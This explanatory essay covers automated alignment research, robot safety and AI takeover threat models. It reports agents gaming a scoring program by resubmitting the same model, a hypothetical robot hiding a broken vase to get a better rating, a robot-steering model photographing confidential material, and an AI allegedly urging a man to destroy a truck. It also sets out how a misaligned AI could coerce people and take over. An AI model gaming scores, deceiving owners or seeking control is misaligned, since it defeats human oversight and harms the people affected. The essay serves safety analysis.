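AI systems can already do alignment research with little human help if a computer can score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak AI model has to train a stronger one, much as people might one day have to train superintelligence. In seven days, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could achieve. In five more days, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 raised this to 97% for about $18,000. Their best method recovered only 47% of the gap on coding tasks, which the agents hadn't worked on, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

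A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered more problems. It included ten known faults in AI models, among them deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into obeying harmful requests).

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent tried again. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. The study disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It also barred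 the agents from training the small model to copy a stronger one.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods helped with almost every fault.

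For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for one of seven faults. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over all their proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

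An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chip it trains models on, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents human ideas as starting points didn't improve their results, so they may not need much guidance in this narrow kind of work.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to aligning superintelligence, but the two models were only two points apart (156 and 158) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. Superintelligence might be much further ahead of whatever is training it.

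These results suggest that m in the formula above could be very large for faults that researchers already know how to measure, but they don't show that C is small. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an AI has been working for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in case it scored higher by chance.

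*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which require judgement. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks in which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one, or combining hundreds of results into an overall assessment of whether the next model is safe.

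Combining the results of several studies is difficult because the studies may share a mistake. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistakes, and training them to win human approval leaves the mistakes that people don't notice.

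Other sciences usually correct such errors through further experiments, as physicists eventually did when they abandoned the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. In alignment, a company might release the dangerous model before anyone found the error. The extra AI labour would then have produced more evidence for the wrong conclusion, and years of apparently rapid progress could yield no usable gain.

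### What robots would add

None of these experiments needed a robot, so early robots would do little to directly speed up the main work of alignment research. They might, however, contribute warnings, new kinds of tests and public attention.

The most common robot failures would probably teach researchers little about alignment. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the Physical AI Safety Institute, predicts that manufacturers will fix failures such as dropping a glass or bumping into someone, because otherwise nobody will buy the robots. The institute is more concerned about robots that do very well in testing and then cause unexpected harm. A cleaning robot that hid a broken vase to get a better rating, for example, would be a useful warning, because its makers would have to ask why it was trying to mislead its owner.

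But software already provides warnings of this kind. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour. Robots would add to these warnings only if they revealed something that software incidents don't, or persuaded people who had ignored those incidents.

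The larger effect may be to persuade people that AI can be dangerous, since anyone can understand a video of a robot hurting someone. That concern could also lead to the wrong rules. After an accident with a kitchen robot, a government might reasonably require emergency stop buttons, lower speeds and softer arms. Such rules would save lives, but they would do nothing to make a superintelligence in a data centre pursue what people intend. Writing and enforcing them could also take up the time of the few officials who understand AI.

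Tests with robots can show whether a model's good behaviour depends on the setting. The institute cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude steered a robot and, when asked, photographed confidential material and gave the user the picture. The same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. It had apparently learned from training to avoid certain kinds of writing, but not a general rule about privacy.

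Robots could also help with physical defences, which alignment research can't provide. Cotra thinks building stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment takes a long time, and that AI might become dangerous before it can help much with manufacturing. With robots, people could make masks and build clean rooms faster. This wouldn't make superintelligence more aligned, so it doesn't count towards the usable gain, but it might leave people better protected against an engineered disease.

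### Whether lessons from robots carry over

Lessons from robot safety are most likely to apply to superintelligence if both use similar AI. Many robot models start as ordinary vision and language models, which developers then train to produce movements. The institute's researchers looked inside such models and found that concepts from the original training survived and still influenced the robot's behaviour. Better tools for finding and changing those concepts might work on other AI systems too.

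Robot models also differ from language models in important ways. Some have a separate component for movement, or generate actions by a method language models don't generally use. The shortage of robot data also limits how many situations researchers can test. The institute argues that safety methods for chatbots therefore won't automatically work on robots. If that is right, methods developed for robots may not automatically work on superintelligence either.

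A larger difficulty is that people can usually see what a robot has done. If it puts a saucepan in the fridge, a child can point out the mistake. There may be no equivalent check when a superintelligence designs a chip or writes a proof that nobody can follow. Years of experience with robots would teach developers how to correct AI when people can judge its work, but Irving's doubts are about cases where they can't.

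Irving gives an example of how easily good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new task. Around 2022, colleagues at DeepMind trained a model that answered factual questions and mostly avoided racist remarks. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Moving a model into a robot is a similar change of setting. If its good behaviour doesn't carry over to the robot, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to superintelligence. Success would be less informative, because the robot may be no more intelligent than the chatbot was.

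The institute also suggests, more speculatively, that contact with the physical world could lead to AI that learns as efficiently as people do. Superintelligence might then develop from robot models, and robot safety research would apply to it directly. But robots would then also help bring superintelligence closer, so researchers would have less time to apply what they had learned.

Companies have raised more than $18.7 billion for robot models and humanoids, according to the institute, which knows of almost no funding specifically for making those models safe. The institute is seeking donations for this work, so it has an interest in describing robot safety as neglected. The first few researchers in the field could probably learn a lot with little funding. But if a robot boom drew many people away from work on superintelligence, alignment research could lose more than it gained.

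### AI that still needs people

Today's AI systems would not last long without people, because power stations would fail and nobody would replace worn-out chips. Cotra explains that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. A misaligned AI with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to keep at least some people alive. This dependence does not protect people from an AI that doesn't understand its situation or doesn't need to keep running to achieve its goals.

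The protection it offers also depends on how many people the AI needs. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that AI would need tens of millions of people at present, and says it matters a great deal whether that number falls to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to control, and any large group of them could stop work. Once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough who are willing to help.

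If the AI industry needs 30 million people, for example, automating 99% of their work leaves 300,000, and automating 99.99% leaves 3,000. Most of the protection would disappear between those two levels. Lee doubts that the number can fall to a few thousand, but adds that if a thousand humanoid bodies were enough, an AI wouldn't need very reliable robots, because it could keep repairing or replacing ones that broke down every week.

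A fairly small number of robots could make a difference. The 7.5 million humanoids in Denain and Rivière's higher production scenario could do the work of about 19 million people, which is the same order of magnitude as Cotra's guess for the AI industry. Most of those robots would work outside the AI industry, and much of the industry's work is not manual. But AI companies could afford to outbid warehouses for robots, so AI might stop depending on human labour long before the rest of the economy did.

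People might not notice when this happened. Cotra expects a period when robots and AI do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are essential. Counting a factory's employees is much easier than knowing whether production would recover if they all disappeared.

### Takeover without robots

An AI might not need robots to take control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. They could manipulate or coerce people into doing this work, including building the machines that would later replace them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, similarly argues that an AI could rule by enslaving people, and would need independent robots only if it wanted to do without people.

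An AI's dependence on people may therefore prevent extinction without preventing takeover. People who are still alive and needed have some chance of regaining control, but they could not bargain by withholding their labour if robots had replaced them.

A more serious reply is that biotechnology could produce the tiny self-replicating machines that Cotra considers plausible. With them, a superintelligence might not need humanoid robots or human workers for long. The longer these machines take to arrive, the more it matters whether ordinary robots are already in place.

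*Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* says that robots would give a hostile AI bodies and make it easier for the AI to secure data centres and other vital infrastructure. But the extra risk could be negligible if superintelligence would probably succeed by other means. The post notes that Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, two well-known writers on AI risk, have argued that AI could take over without general-purpose robots, but have not addressed how much risk such robots would add.

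The Physical AI Safety Institute thinks robots would matter because people are unreliable accomplices for an AI. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit near Miami airport and destroy a truck. The man got tired of waiting for the truck and went home, whereas a robot might have stayed. The institute concedes that persuading someone to act is certainly easier for today's AI than controlling a robot well enough to do the same thing, but it expects this to change.

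### When a long lead does net harm

Early robots can increase the overall risk even if they help alignment research. Let p be the chance that superintelligence is misaligned, and q the chance that it takes over if it is. The overall risk is p × q. Alignment progress lowers p, while a world full of robots probably raises q. The numbers in this table are hypothetical.

| Case | p | q | Risk of takeover |
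|---|---|---|---|
| No early robots | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Short lead, few robots | 28% | 62% | 17.4% |
| Long lead, robots everywhere | 25% | 80% | 20% |

The long lead produces the most alignment progress but also the highest risk. Robots then raise q by a third, so p would have to fall by more than a quarter, to below 22.5%, for the lead to do more good than harm.

The result changes if superintelligence would almost certainly win even without robots. If q is 95% without them, the risk is 28.5%. Robots can raise q to at most 100%, so with p at 25% the risk falls to 25%. People therefore have less reason to fear early robots if they think a misaligned superintelligence would be practically unstoppable, and more reason if they think that factories, power stations and human workers would hold it back for years.

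The calculation also treats all takeovers as equally bad. If robots turned a takeover that people might survive into one that killed everyone, early robots could be harmful even in the second row, where the risk of takeover falls slightly.

A longer lead raises q almost automatically, because companies profit from making and using robots and will build more of them in the extra time. On the production estimates above, a ten-year lead would be long enough to build 100 million. A longer lead raises p only if governments delay superintelligence, or if somebody hires more researchers and assigns AI labour to alignment.

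If robots arrived after superintelligence, it would still need people for a time. For example, if superintelligence came in 2034 and self-sufficient AI in 2037, people's work would remain essential for three years, and they might use that time to discover that something was wrong and shut the system down. If enough robots were already in place, there would be no such period. Whether those three years would be more valuable than three years of preparation beforehand depends on whether people could still recognise and stop a misaligned superintelligence.

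Governments could try to keep some of that protection by requiring people to run power stations and chip factories even after robots could run them. Alignment researchers would still benefit from any delay or extra funding that robots had led to. But owners would give up cheaper and faster production, and Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate this work.
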